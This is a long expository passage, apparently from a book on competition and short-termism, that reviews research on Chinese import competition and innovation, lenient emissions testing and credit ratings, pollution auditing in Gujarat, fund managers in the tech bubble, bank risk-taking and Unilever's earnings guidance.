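Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2015), in *Trade Induced Technical Change?*, studied firms in twelve European countries from 1996 to 2007. Rich countries had used quotas to limit textile and clothing imports since the 1950s. After China joined the WTO in December 2001, they removed their quotas on Chinese goods in two waves, in 2002 and 2005, and imports of the affected products from China rose by an average of 240%. The quotas had covered 77% of cotton fabric products but only 2% of wool ones. This difference probably reflected each industry's bargaining power in the 1950s, so it should have little to do with which firms were about to invent something.

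Across all manufacturing, a rise of ten percentage points in China's share of imports was associated with 3.2% more patents per firm. Exposed firms also bought more computers per worker, became more productive and spent more on research, even though their profitability fell. The effect on patents was larger in the quota comparison. One possible reason is that engineers and machines committed to an old product have less to do once imports make it unprofitable, so a firm gives up less by moving them to a new one. If these results are right, competition made firms invest more in their future.

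Campbell and Mau (2020), in *On “Trade Induced Technical Change”*, found a serious problem with the patent result. Many firms have no patents in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so Bloom and his co-authors added one to every firm's count before calculating growth. Campbell and Mau used the original textile data to show that this strongly affects the calculated growth when the counts are small.

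| Textile firms | Average patents, 2000 | Average patents, 2005 | Change | Change after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the end of quotas | 0.72 | 0.042 | −94% | −39% |
| Not exposed | 1.97 | 0.11 | −94% | −63% |

Patents fell by the same proportion in both groups, but after adding one, the exposed firms appear to have done much better. (The fall itself is mostly an illusion. The data dates each patent by its application, and many of the later applications were probably still pending.)

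The original authors had run one check with a method that can handle zeros, but Campbell and Mau found coding errors in it, including that it still added one to the patent counts. When they stopped adding one, the link between Chinese imports and patents was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the version they believe the original authors intended to run, more imports were associated with fewer patents.

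Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2021), in *A reply to Campbell and Mau*, argue that the criticism concerns only one of their nine results, and that their results on productivity, computers and the growth of advanced firms do not depend on that one. But patents are the best evidence of long-term investment, since a firm may buy computers for a quick saving. Their finding that research spending rose does not rely on patent counts, though it comes from comparing industries with faster and slower import growth rather than from the quotas. The European evidence is therefore too weak to show either that competition increased invention or that firms sacrificed their future.

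### American firms cut research as they shrank

In *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020), Autor, Dorn and colleagues matched US patents to listed manufacturers and followed the firms from 1991 to 2007. American demand for imports might affect research, so they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the import growth driven by changes in China.

For each percentage point of an industry's US market that Chinese imports gained, an exposed firm's outcomes fell relative to those of less exposed firms:

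| Outcome | Fall for each point of Chinese imports |
|---|---|
| Worldwide sales | 0.8% |
| Research spending | 1.0% |
| Plant and equipment | 1.3% |
| Stock-market value | 1.7% |
| Patents | 1.1% to 1.4%, depending on what else they allowed for |

The negative effect of Chinese imports on patents appears only after allowing for earlier trends in two industries. Computer makers faced a surge of Chinese imports, but their patenting had already begun to boom, while chemical firms faced few imports and had long been stagnant. These trends might explain why Zhang, in *Escaping Chinese Import Competition?*, found that US manufacturers patented more as Chinese imports grew between 1991 and 2004. Autor and his co-authors also considered whether the exposed industries had run out of things to invent, which seems unlikely because universities and government bodies did not patent less in the same fields.

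These results support the claim that competition changes what firms do, but they don't look much like short-termism. Research fell roughly in line with sales, and plant and equipment fell at least as much, which suggests that firms were shrinking rather than sacrificing future results for present ones. In Terry's data, by contrast, firms that barely met their earnings forecasts cut research more than spending on machines. The public may lose from the reduced research in either case.

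Weaker firms are a partial exception. Among firms with less capital per worker than their industry's average, patents fell by 2.4% for each point that imports rose, while patents at better-equipped firms barely changed. Less profitable and more indebted firms also seem to have fared worse, though chance could explain those differences. At firms with little capital or low profits, patents fell even relative to sales and staff numbers, so the firms' shrinking can't fully explain the drop.

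This is what Aghion's model predicts for followers, for whom research is no longer profitable. It would also fit firms that still had worthwhile projects but could not afford them. Only in the second case does competition destroy investment that would have made the firm more valuable. There is some evidence that a lack of money can be the obstacle. Griffith and Van Reenen describe a study of prosecuted US cartels by Kang (2020), who found that firms innovated more while they were fixing prices than after the authorities stopped them, and attributed this to easier finance. But they also cite research showing that innovation rose substantially after the US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, so protection from competition does not reliably increase innovation.

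### Why Europe and America might differ

Autor and colleagues suggest that the theory could reconcile their results with the European ones. Earlier research had found wider gaps between the best and worst firms in American industries than in European ones. Wider gaps would mean that more American firms are followers, so competition should discourage more of them from spending on research. Europe's trade with China was also more balanced, which may have made the shock milder.

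They also ran the textile-quota test on American firms. Patents fell in the industries that lost the most protection, the reverse of the original European finding. However, the American test uses only 495 observations, and the estimate becomes too imprecise to rely on when they allow for a separate trend in each detailed industry.

Campbell and Mau's corrections remove much of the conflict between the European and American results. If Chinese imports had no effect on European patents, or reduced them, Europe and the United States differ at most in the size of the effect. The contrast between strong and weak American firms is better evidence for the theory than the contrast between continents, because it compares firms in one country using one method.

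### Whether past research protected firms

If competition punishes long-term investment, firms that had invested heavily in research should fare badly against Chinese imports. Comparing them directly with other firms would be misleading, though, because a well-run firm may both do more research and cope better with competition. Hombert and Matray addressed this problem by using differences in state tax credits for research. Minnesota introduced a credit in 1982, and by 2006, 32 states offered them, some far more generous than others. A firm whose inventors worked in a generous state had a reason to do more research that was unrelated to how well it was run.

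They applied this to 3,334 US manufacturers and compared a firm at the 25th percentile of accumulated research with one at the 75th. The table shows the effect of a large rise in Chinese imports (one standard deviation).

| Outcome | Average effect of the imports | How much smaller the loss was at the high-research firm |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales growth | −1.8 percentage points | 0.9 points |
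| Return on assets | −1.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Growth in plant and equipment | −1.6 points | 1.4 points |

Job growth fell by 1.3 percentage points a year at the low-research firm, while the fall at the high-research firm was not statistically significant. Research seems to protect firms by giving them products that others do not sell. When imports rose, firms that had done more research made their products more distinctive, and research helped most in industries where products differ a lot. In Hombert and Matray's model, research that only makes production cheaper gives no such protection, because price competition erodes the advantage.

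This is strong evidence against the idea that competition punishes long-term investment, at least in this setting. Firms that had invested more in research lost less, and they did not have to survive a long wait for the benefit. The evidence does not show that the research was worth its full cost, part of which taxpayers paid. Hombert and Matray measured research that firms had built up before a given year's imports arrived. When people talk about resisting competitive pressure, they have in mind something closer to a firm that refuses to cut its laboratory while its sales are collapsing, and such a firm could still run out of money.

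European data on closures provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. Bloom and his co-authors followed firms that were alive in 2000 and had patented at some time since 1978. Only 2.3% of them had closed by 2005. A ten-point rise in Chinese imports was associated with a rise of about 0.6 points in that rate, though this could be due to chance, and the risk rose more for firms with few patents. The narrower quota comparison included only 37 closures, and it could not confirm that patents protected a firm. The study also counted firms bought by another company as survivors, so its closure rate would not include a patient firm that had to sell itself to a rival.

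## Emissions inspectors and rating agencies that lose customers by being strict

Some firms can win customers by bending a rule for them, especially when the customer is paying to be evaluated. Drivers pay garages to test their cars' emissions, companies pay agencies to rate their bonds, and factories pay auditors to measure their pollution. These customers usually want a favourable result, even though the public needs an accurate one. A garage, agency or auditor that refuses to be lenient may therefore lose business, and researchers can sometimes observe that loss directly.

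### Emissions tests in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 sites in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state requires the tests but leaves them to private firms, including repair shops, dealers and petrol stations. It fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages can compete for customers on the test result but not on price. The fee is small next to what a loyal customer spends on servicing and repairs, which one estimate put at over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee.

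The test reads fault records from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase them by disconnecting the battery, and the computer then needs some driving to complete its self-checks again. The rules let a car take the test with one or two checks incomplete, so it may pass before the computer finds the fault again.

Bennett and colleagues measured local competition by counting the other test sites within 0.2 miles of each site, or about two city blocks. The average was 1.6. They then compared pass rates, controlling for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each additional rival was associated with a 0.09 percentage point rise in the pass rate. Since 93% of cars pass, this is roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise fail. The first rival had about three times this effect, and pass rates kept rising up to the fifth or sixth.

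The effect does not appear for every kind of car and test site, as it should if cars in crowded areas were simply cleaner.

| Group | Rise in the pass rate for each extra rival |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000, which may have two checks incomplete | 0.25 points |
| Cars from 2001 onwards, which may have only one | About zero |
| Ordinary cars | 0.11 points |
| Luxury cars, whose owners switch garages less | Not distinguishable from zero |
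| Established garages | 0.07 points |
| Garages in their first year of testing | 0.29 points |

Pass rates also did not rise with the number of neighbours at the 442 sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars. The effect appears where cheating is easy and customers can leave, which is good evidence that garages cheat to keep customers. But garages choose where to open, so Bennett and colleagues do not claim to have proved that competition caused the effect.

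New garages can't attract drivers with a discount, and most soon stop testing. Of those that began during the study, 40% stopped within a year and another 34% in the second year. In Bennett and colleagues' estimates, new garages were more lenient than established ones only in crowded areas, although the paper describes the newcomers as leading a "race to the bottom". With no rival nearby, a new garage passed about one percentage point fewer cars than an established one. It passed more only when it had at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, as about 6% of sites did.

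Strict garages lost customers. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. It is less clear whether strict garages also closed more often. Among sites with a nearby rival, 9.1% were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 10.9% of sites without one. Strict garages may have closed or become more lenient, and either would produce this gap. The study therefore supports the claim that competition makes garages lenient better than the claim that it drives strict ones out of business.

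The results don't help to decide between Shleifer's theory and Dewatripont and Tirole's, because both predict more cheating as competition increases when a regulator fixes the price.

### Why a patient garage would cheat

A garage that cared only about this month's income would have a reason to fail more cars, because failed cars need repairs. When it passes a car, it gives up a possible repair job now to keep a customer for years. Leniency becomes more attractive the more the garage values the future, whereas in the price war, patience helped firms hold back.

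Leniency is therefore mainly non-cooperative rather than short-sighted. The garage keeps its customer and the driver keeps the car, while people nearby breathe the exhaust. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles. The dirtiest 1% of cars produce about 20% of all emissions, so on average each pollutes about as much as 20 average cars, but nobody knows how many of the wrongly passed cars were that dirty.

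A garage that cheated discreetly could reasonably expect to stay in business, so cheating was not necessarily short-sighted. In 2010 New York officials audited test sites nearly 7,000 times. These audits and customers' complaints led them to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109.

### Competition among credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade bonds from AAA, the safest, down to D, for default. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but since the early 1970s the companies that issue the bonds have paid for most of them. The change came as cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

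Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated credit rating until Fitch expanded through mergers. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in a typical industry in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used those differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to study how Moody's and S&P responded.

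Ratings from S&P and Moody's rose where Fitch gained market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, roughly one firm in five had a rating one step better, or one in nine after allowing for differences between firms and changes in their finances. The ratings also became less informative. In one test, where Fitch's share was low, firms in S&P's riskier, "speculative" grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms in its safer grades, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

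Figures from companies' accounts predicted defaults as well as before, so defaults had not simply become harder to foresee. But some unmeasured feature of an industry could have both attracted Fitch and pushed ratings up. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) reopened the question for this reason, so the result is better treated as contested. The effect also seems to depend on which competitor is growing. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that S&P and Moody's gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a smaller agency, did.

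### Agencies that lost deals

Moody's and S&P rate almost every US corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't avoid a strict rating by not hiring one of them. A bank that packages mortgages into bonds can, because an agency needs the bank's information to rate those bonds. The bank divides each package into slices, and the lower slices take the first losses. A strict agency requires the lower slices to make up more of the package before it will rate the top slice AAA, which makes the deal less profitable for the bank.

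S&P lost a large deal for the Japanese bank Mizuho in 2004 because it required a much larger cushion against losses than Moody's did, according to an employee's email among the exhibits of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. In another email that year, quoted in the Center for Public Integrity's *Yielding to Wall Street, raters drink the Kool-Aid*, an S&P employee discussed "adjusting" the agency's procedures because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals".

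Moody's also lost business when it began to demand larger cushions against losses on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. Banks then left it out of seven of the next ten deals, *Moody's fighting talk on structured CMBS* reports. Banks began dropping its ratings again in 2013, when Moody's asked for more protection against increasingly risky loans, according to Financial Advisor's *Ratings Shopping Imperiled by Move Against S&P* (2014).

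In these cases, strict firms clearly lost business, but that does not show that strictness made Moody's less valuable in the long run. The seven deals it missed had the weakest collateral of the ten, so it also avoided vouching for the bonds most likely to damage its reputation. Moody's could go without those deals for a while because it had other kinds of bonds to rate. A small agency that rated only commercial mortgage bonds might not have survived.

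S&P's history in the same market suggests that leniency can win customers back. Banks stopped hiring it for a large class of commercial mortgage bonds in late 2011 because of a procedural mistake, not because it was strict. S&P tried to return in 2012 with new rating criteria, according to the SEC order quoted by NYU School of Law. *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market* reports that after losing the business, S&P gave higher ratings than other agencies gave the same deals, especially large deals and those from important issuers, and recovered part of its market.

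S&P's recovery led to fraud charges over its commercial mortgage ratings. In January 2015 it agreed to pay more than $58 million to settle them, the SEC (2015) announced, and another $19 million to New York and Massachusetts. It also agreed to halt part of this business for a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S&P settles charges tied to ratings of mortgage-backed securities* (2015).

Lenient ratings may therefore have been partly short-sighted. Before the financial crisis, an S&P insider warned colleagues by email that bending the criteria to win deals endangered the whole company (Computerworld New Zealand, *Bank email archives thrown open in financial crash report*). In July 2007 S&P and Moody's had to downgrade large numbers of mortgage bonds that they had called safe only months earlier. S&P's reputation suffered, but in 2014 it still rated 75% of new bonds backed by commercial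 mortgages to a single borrower. Investors who had trusted the ratings bore much of the loss.

### When a reputation for strictness pays

The usual reply is that lenient evaluators make their own judgments worthless. If an agency gave every bond an AAA, investors would learn nothing from the grade and issuers would stop paying for it. An agency that thinks ahead should therefore protect its reputation by being strict. Becker and Milbourn cite a study that offers some support for this. It covered Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002, before Fitch had gained much market share, and found that concern for reputation outweighed the wish to please issuers.

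Reputation works best when paying customers want the truth and soon learn whether they got it. Investors who use share analysts' forecasts, for example, pay for them indirectly and can check many of them within months. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that competition improved the analysts' work. A bond, by contrast, may not mature until ten or twenty years after an agency first rates it.

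Some customers who are being judged may also want a strict assessment. When S&P began rating insurance companies in competition with the established agency A.M. Best, the ratings became more informative. One possible reason is that a sound insurer gains from a second good rating, from a stricter agency, that its weaker rivals could not get.

A garage with a reputation for leniency attracts customers, because drivers need only a pass and the state accepts it whichever garage issued it. Rating agencies face some of the same pressure. Rules forbid many pension funds from buying bonds below a certain grade, so a high enough grade is valuable to an issuer even if it is inaccurate. Investors who already own a bond do not want it downgraded either. Ray McDaniel, then chief executive of Moody's, complained that the market "actually penalizes quality", according to *Rating agencies "sold their souls"*.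 Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes him adding that quality had "surprisingly few friends".

Becker and Milbourn explain their results by arguing that competition can also make a good reputation less valuable. Suppose an agency earns 10 a year for as long as investors trust it. At a discount rate of 8%, its earnings from next year onwards are worth 10 / 0.08, or 125, today. If inflating its ratings would bring in an extra 40 this year but end the business afterwards, it should stay honest. Now suppose competition cuts its yearly profit to 3. Its future earnings are then worth only 37.5, less than the 40 from inflating, so it gains by inflating even though its discount rate has not changed.

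### Changing who pays the auditor

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested another remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly environmental audit there. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, as in most audit markets. The average fee was about $480, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

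Independent engineers checked the auditors' figures by measuring the same pollutants at the same places. At factories under the normal system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were over it. The auditors' figures also clustered just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the state's pollution regulator changed the system in four ways:

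- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were more accurate earned more.

Under the normal system, auditors falsely reported 29% of all readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the factory wasn't paying them. Better auditors joining the scheme can't explain that difference, since it compares the same firms in the same years.

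Honest audits also reduced the factories' average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, discharged less into the water. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefit at $7,300 per factory and the cost at $1,300.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, and they probably depend on one another. A flat fee would do little if the factory could still choose its auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor whom nobody checked could still take a bribe. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect.

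Under the reform, a factory could no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract. The reform did not work by protecting auditors from competition, since more of them applied to join than it had work for. Research on credit ratings that Duflo and colleagues cite also suggests that who pays matters. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by issuers and the other by investors, and found that the gap between the ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

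## Banks and fund managers that held back during booms

An investor who avoids overpriced shares has better prospects than a strict garage, which loses its customers for good because nothing later rewards the drivers who stayed. Share prices eventually fall, and the investor's loyal clients may then come out ahead. But clients may leave, or an employer may lose patience, before prices fall.

### Two investors who avoided technology shares

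Julian Robertson co-founded Tiger Management in 1980 with $8.8 million. It ran hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and can bet on prices falling as well as rising. By August 1998 the funds held $21 billion and had returned 31.7% a year after fees, according to the closing letter published by CNNMoney (2000). Robertson bought shares that looked cheap and bet against ones that looked expensive, so he largely stayed out of the technology boom. In the year and a half after August 1998, investors withdrew $7.7 billion and the funds shrank to $6 billion. On 30 March 2000, the month in which the technology-heavy Nasdaq peaked, he announced he was returning what was left.

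Robertson wrote that technology shares had become a "Ponzi pyramid destined for collapse", but that buying them was the only way to produce good short-term results. He admitted he had no advantage in predicting when they would collapse. By the end of the year, the most expensive Nasdaq shares had lost more than half their gains since early 1998.

Tiger had other problems besides avoiding technology stocks. Fortune (2022) traces investors' withdrawals to a losing bet on the yen in 1998. Withdrawals account for only about half of the $15 billion decline, and most of the rest must have been investment losses. Some clients probably left because the manager had made ordinary mistakes.

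Tony Dye is a clearer case. He was chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a large British pension fund manager owned by the Swiss bank UBS. In 1996, with the FTSE 100 index of British shares at about 4,000, he argued that the market was overvalued and moved about £7 billion of clients' money out of it. Prices kept rising. In 1999 the firm came 66th out of 67 in a performance table and lost more clients than any competitor, according to the 2008 obituary *Tony Dye*. Dye left in March 2000, days before technology shares began to fall. In the 2005 profile *Tony Dye*, he told Coggan that he had left partly by choice and partly because he was pushed.

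In the following quarter, Phillips & Drew's main fund rose from 63rd place to first. It was still 63rd over twelve months and 56th over five years, according to The Independent's *Phillips & Drew tops pension performance table*. Maha Khan Phillips reports that UBS had feared a mass exodus of investors and that within three years it had dropped both the firm's name and its extreme style of investing. Many managers who had bought technology shares kept their jobs.

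Dye's clients were not clearly wrong to leave. The FTSE 100 did not fall below 4,000 again until 2002, so a client who ignored him in 1996 and sold in early 2000 did far better than one who took his advice. Alastair Ross Goobey, another prominent British investor, called the strategy "appalling" as a business decision and said one should never bet everything on a single view, as Verdin (2002) reports in *Dot.com doomsters see more share falls*. Dye replied that he had only declined to buy companies at absurd prices. He was right that prices were too high, but he expected the fall several years too early, and his firm depended on his timing as well as his judgment of prices.

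### Hedge funds that rode the bubble

In finance, the counterpart to Friedman's argument about market selection is that well-informed investors will sell overpriced shares until the price is right. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, tested this claim on 53 hedge fund managers, using the lists of shares that large investors must file every quarter. They defined technology shares as those of the 20% of Nasdaq companies with the highest prices relative to sales.

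In March 2000 these shares made up 31% of the hedge funds' holdings, compared with 21% of the whole market. The funds had raised the proportion from 16% to 29% in a single quarter of 1999, just before the last surge in prices. The filings leave out bets on falling prices, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also checked the funds' returns and found that such bets did not cancel the exposure.

The managers seem to have traded technology shares skilfully. They tended to sell each company's shares before the price collapsed, and their technology holdings beat similar shares by about 4.5% a quarter. They had no such advantage in the rest of the market. Buying overpriced shares was therefore not short-sighted for the average fund in the study, though other investors had to be holding the shares when they fell. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (Griffin, Harris and colleagues, 2011) found that institutions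 sold heavily in March 2000 while individuals bought faster than before.

Buying into a bubble was risky too. The investor George Soros's main fund bet against internet shares too early in 1999, then bought technology shares and lost about a fifth of its value when prices fell, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2000). The fund's two leading managers left. But Soros could reorganise his fund, whereas Tiger, which had the least technology exposure of the large managers, had closed.

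### Why clients leave too soon

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had described the problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997), before the boom. Arbitrage here means betting that a wrong price will correct itself. Most people who do this manage other people's money. Their clients cannot tell whether a loss comes from a bad idea or from a good one that has yet to pay off, so they judge by recent results. If a wrong price gets worse before it gets better, the fund loses money, clients withdraw money, and the manager has to sell just when the opportunity is largest.

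In their model, for every dollar a fund loses, its assets fall by *a* dollars, where *a* is at least 1. If *a* is 1, clients withdraw nothing. If *a* is 3, clients withdraw another two dollars for every dollar the fund loses and add two for every dollar it gains.

Suppose two funds start with 100 each and *a* is 3. The careful fund bets against a bubble, loses 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, and would gain 60% in the third. The other fund invests in the bubble, gains 15% in each of the first two years and loses 25% in the third. A fund needs assets of at least 40 to cover its costs.

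| End of year | Careful fund: value of 100 left invested | Careful fund: total assets | Riding fund: value of 100 left invested | Riding fund: total assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 115 | 145 |
| 2 | 72 | 28 | 132 | 210 |
| 3 | 115, had it stayed open | Closed | 99 | 53 |

The careful fund has the better investment but closes a year before it pays off, so its clients get back 72 instead of 115. If both managers charge 1% of assets at the start of each year, the fund that rides the boom collects 4.55 in fees over three years, while the careful fund collects 1.70. A manager who foresees all of this may therefore still prefer to ride the boom.

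Either of two changes would have saved the careful fund. If its clients had been unable to withdraw, its assets would have fallen only to 72. If it had put half its money into the bet and kept the rest in cash earning nothing, it would have lost 5% and then 10%. Its assets would have fallen no lower than about 60, even with *a* at 3, and 100 left invested would have grown to 111, so it would have given up very little return.

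Research cited by Brunnermeier and Nagel confirms that clients withdraw money from funds that perform badly, including hedge funds whose contracts restrict withdrawals. The funds might have ended the bubble sooner by acting together, but each had reason to wait for the others to sell, since few had more than $20 billion and Nasdaq companies were worth over $5 trillion.

### Citigroup and the lending boom

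Charles Prince, then chief executive of Citigroup, gave the best-known statement of this predicament in July 2007: "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." He was talking about loans for corporate takeovers, which banks were making on ever looser terms. Prince later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, that no bank could credibly pull out alone, and that he had suggested regulators tighten standards for all of them. He also compared a bank to a baseball team whose players have no contracts. If Citigroup had sat out for a year, he said in testimony covered by The Independent's *Citigroup bosses under fire for role in credit meltdown*, its staff would have gone to competitors.

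Prince's remark is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because he had good reason to blame competition and takeover loans did not cause his downfall. Citigroup held $43 billion of mortgage-backed securities that were considered safe, and had to write off $30 billion of them. Prince resigned in November 2007, and the government later put $45 billion into the bank. The board had first discussed these securities in September 2007, and Prince said that top-rated assets would not normally have worried anyone. He also kept nearly all his Citigroup shares as they fell from $50 to below $1. He seems more likely to have missed the risk than to have knowingly taken it to keep up with rivals.

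### Toronto-Dominion's early exit

In 2005 the Canadian bank Toronto-Dominion (TD) was one of the world's ten largest dealers in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults. During the boom, its chief executive, Ed Clark, decided to close much of its business outside Canada in structured products, which repackage the risks of loans and other assets. In IR Impact's *Outgoing TD Bank CEO Ed Clark on being an investor favorite* (2014), Clark recalled that many investors disliked the decision and that a competitor called him stupid.

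The exit cost little for a bank of TD's size. On TD Bank's results call of August 2005, executives reported restructuring charges of C$22 million and C$15 million and an after-tax loss of C$30 million on the sale of one portfolio. According to Investment Executive, the wholesale division's profit fell 66% to C$41 million in the next quarter, partly because markets were weak, but the Canadian branches earned C$443 million. TD Bank (2005) reported that its shareholders earned 16.9% that year, compared with an average of 12.9% at the other four major Canadian banks, so other good news outweighed any penalty investors imposed for the exit.

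Clark may also have given up less than he later suggested. American Banker's *Lifetime Achievement Honoree* presents the exit as an ethical choice that he expected to hurt profits. But GlobalCapital's *TD Set To Cutback Exotics* quoted an internal memo at the time that attributed the exit to missed profit targets and a business too small to support its costs. Clark did cite caution before the crisis, though, telling investors in August 2005 that he no longer liked the balance of risk and reward.

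Clark (2009) told a US Senate committee in *Testimony of W Edmund Clark* that Canadian banks had written down about C$18 billion by May 2009, while TD had written down almost nothing. TD overtook Royal Bank of Canada at the end of 2013 to become the country's largest bank by assets. Acquisitions in the United States explain much of TD's growth, and Canadian banks in general came through the crisis well. TD's exit spared it some losses, but we cannot say how much of the bank's later success came from that decision.

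### Does competition make banks take more risk?

In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley argued that competition makes banks less cautious because it shrinks their future profits, so they have less to lose by failing. Becker and Milbourn later applied the same reasoning to rating agencies. Keeley found that American banks with more market power held more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer.

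Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, set out the condition for a bank to stay prudent:

extra profit from gambling this year ≤ chance that the gamble ruins the bank × present value of its future profits.

A bank with the same figures as the rating agency in the earlier example would have future profits worth 125 until competition cut them to 37.5. Before the cut, it would decline a gamble that adds 5 this year but carries a 10% chance of ruin, because the expected loss of future profits is 12.5. After the cut, the expected loss is only 3.75, so it would accept. That choice is non-cooperative rather than short-sighted, because depositors or their insurer bear part of the loss if the bank fails.

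Regulators can make bank owners put in more capital, so that they lose more if the bank fails. Hellmann and his co-authors point out that capital is expensive, so this also reduces future profits, which weakens one reason for caution. They suggest adding a limit on the interest banks may pay on deposits.

Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*. They observed that borrowers, too, choose how much risk to take. A bank with little competition charges more for loans, which leaves borrowers less profit from safe projects and makes risky ones more attractive. Competition lowers loan rates, so borrowers choose safer projects and fewer of them default. Martinez-Miera and Repullo (2010), in *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?*, added that lower rates also reduce the income from loans that are repaid, which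 banks need to cover losses on the ones that aren't. In their model, competition tends to make banks safer where there are few of them and riskier where there are many.

The best recent evidence mostly favours Keeley. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, used a nineteenth-century US rule that required twice as much capital to found a national bank in a town of just over 6,000 people as in one just under. When a census put a town's population above 6,000, it became harder for new banks to enter, but the requirement for existing banks stayed the same. Banks in towns that were easier to enter lent more, took more risk and were more likely to fail. Those towns also had more economic activity, so the extra lending was not simply wasted.

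*Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?* (Jiang, Levine and Lin, 2017) examines a more recent change. American states opened their borders to one another's banks at different times in the 1980s and 1990s, and nearby banks were the most likely to enter. Banks that faced more of this competition became less profitable, relaxed their lending standards and took more risk. Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism may still operate, but something else outweighed it in these two settings.

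### What allowed some to wait

TD had a profitable Canadian retail bank to protect. That business was earning a 23.3% return on invested capital in mid-2005, and by 2008 retail banking brought in about 90% of TD's profit, according to Euromoney's *Awards for Excellence 2008* (2008). TD could close an unpopular business without risking the rest of the bank. Missing a boom in credit derivatives gave its depositors, most of them insured, no reason to leave.

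Robertson controlled his own firm, so no employer could dismiss him, but his investors could withdraw their money. Dye faced impatient clients and an impatient owner, and he had staked the whole firm's reputation on one forecast. Even after Robertson was proved right, clients again withdrew their money when he returned to managing outside investments, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Julian Robertson's second dalliance with investors disappoints*.

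Stable funding and several sources of income allow a bank to hold back during a boom, but do not guarantee that it will. Citigroup also had insured deposits and a wide range of businesses, yet it was still expanding its takeover lending in July 2007.

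## Companies that openly refused short-term pressure

Toronto-Dominion left structured products without presenting the decision as a matter of principle. Other companies have said publicly that they put the long term first. Some people cite Unilever, which makes Dove soap and Hellmann's mayonnaise, as evidence that patience pays, while others cite the French food company Danone as evidence that markets punish it. Both examples are less clear than the people citing them suggest.

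### Unilever stops giving forecasts

Paul Polman, who became Unilever's chief executive in January 2009, is famous for refusing to give investors quarterly earnings guidance. He later presented this as a deliberate break with short-term investors. At the time, however, he blamed the uncertain economy when Unilever declined on 5 February to forecast its 2009 results or stand by its 2010 targets, according to Just Food. Those targets included an operating margin of at least 15%. The finance chief did not want to be "caught hostage by our own guidance", according to the news site Shine.

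The shares fell that morning, by about 8% in most later accounts. But investors also learned from the same announcement that Unilever's sales volumes had shrunk by 1.6% in the last quarter of 2008 as it raised prices steeply. It had also cut its advertising "in line with reductions in spend by competitors", according to its results statement on FinancialReports. We can't tell how much of the fall was a penalty for refusing to give forecasts.

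A year later Unilever reversed course on advertising. In the last quarter of 2009 it raised advertising and promotion spending by 2.4 percentage points of sales, and volumes grew by 5%, according to FoodBev. Commodity costs had fallen, and Unilever's operating margin before one-off items also rose by a percentage point, so it did not have to choose between advertising and profit. A company that cared only about that quarter's profit might still have kept the money.

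Investors had mixed views of Polman's first year. Just Food quoted an analyst who gave him "ten out of ten". But Unilever's shares fell again on results day in February 2010, and The Grocer reported that some people close to the company blamed this partly on his continued refusal to give guidance. The other main reason was weak sales in Western Europe. Sales for the quarter also missed analysts' forecasts, at €9.66 billion instead of €9.87 billion, according to RTÉ's *Unilever's fourth quarter profit down 24%*. Analysts had kept making forecasts without the company's help, so Unilever could still miss them.

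Unilever's refusal did not last, either. The company had told investors to expect sales growth of 3% to 5% for 2008, according to StatementDog's transcript of its results call. By April 2018, with Polman still in charge, it was giving the same range for the year ahead (Unilever, 2018).

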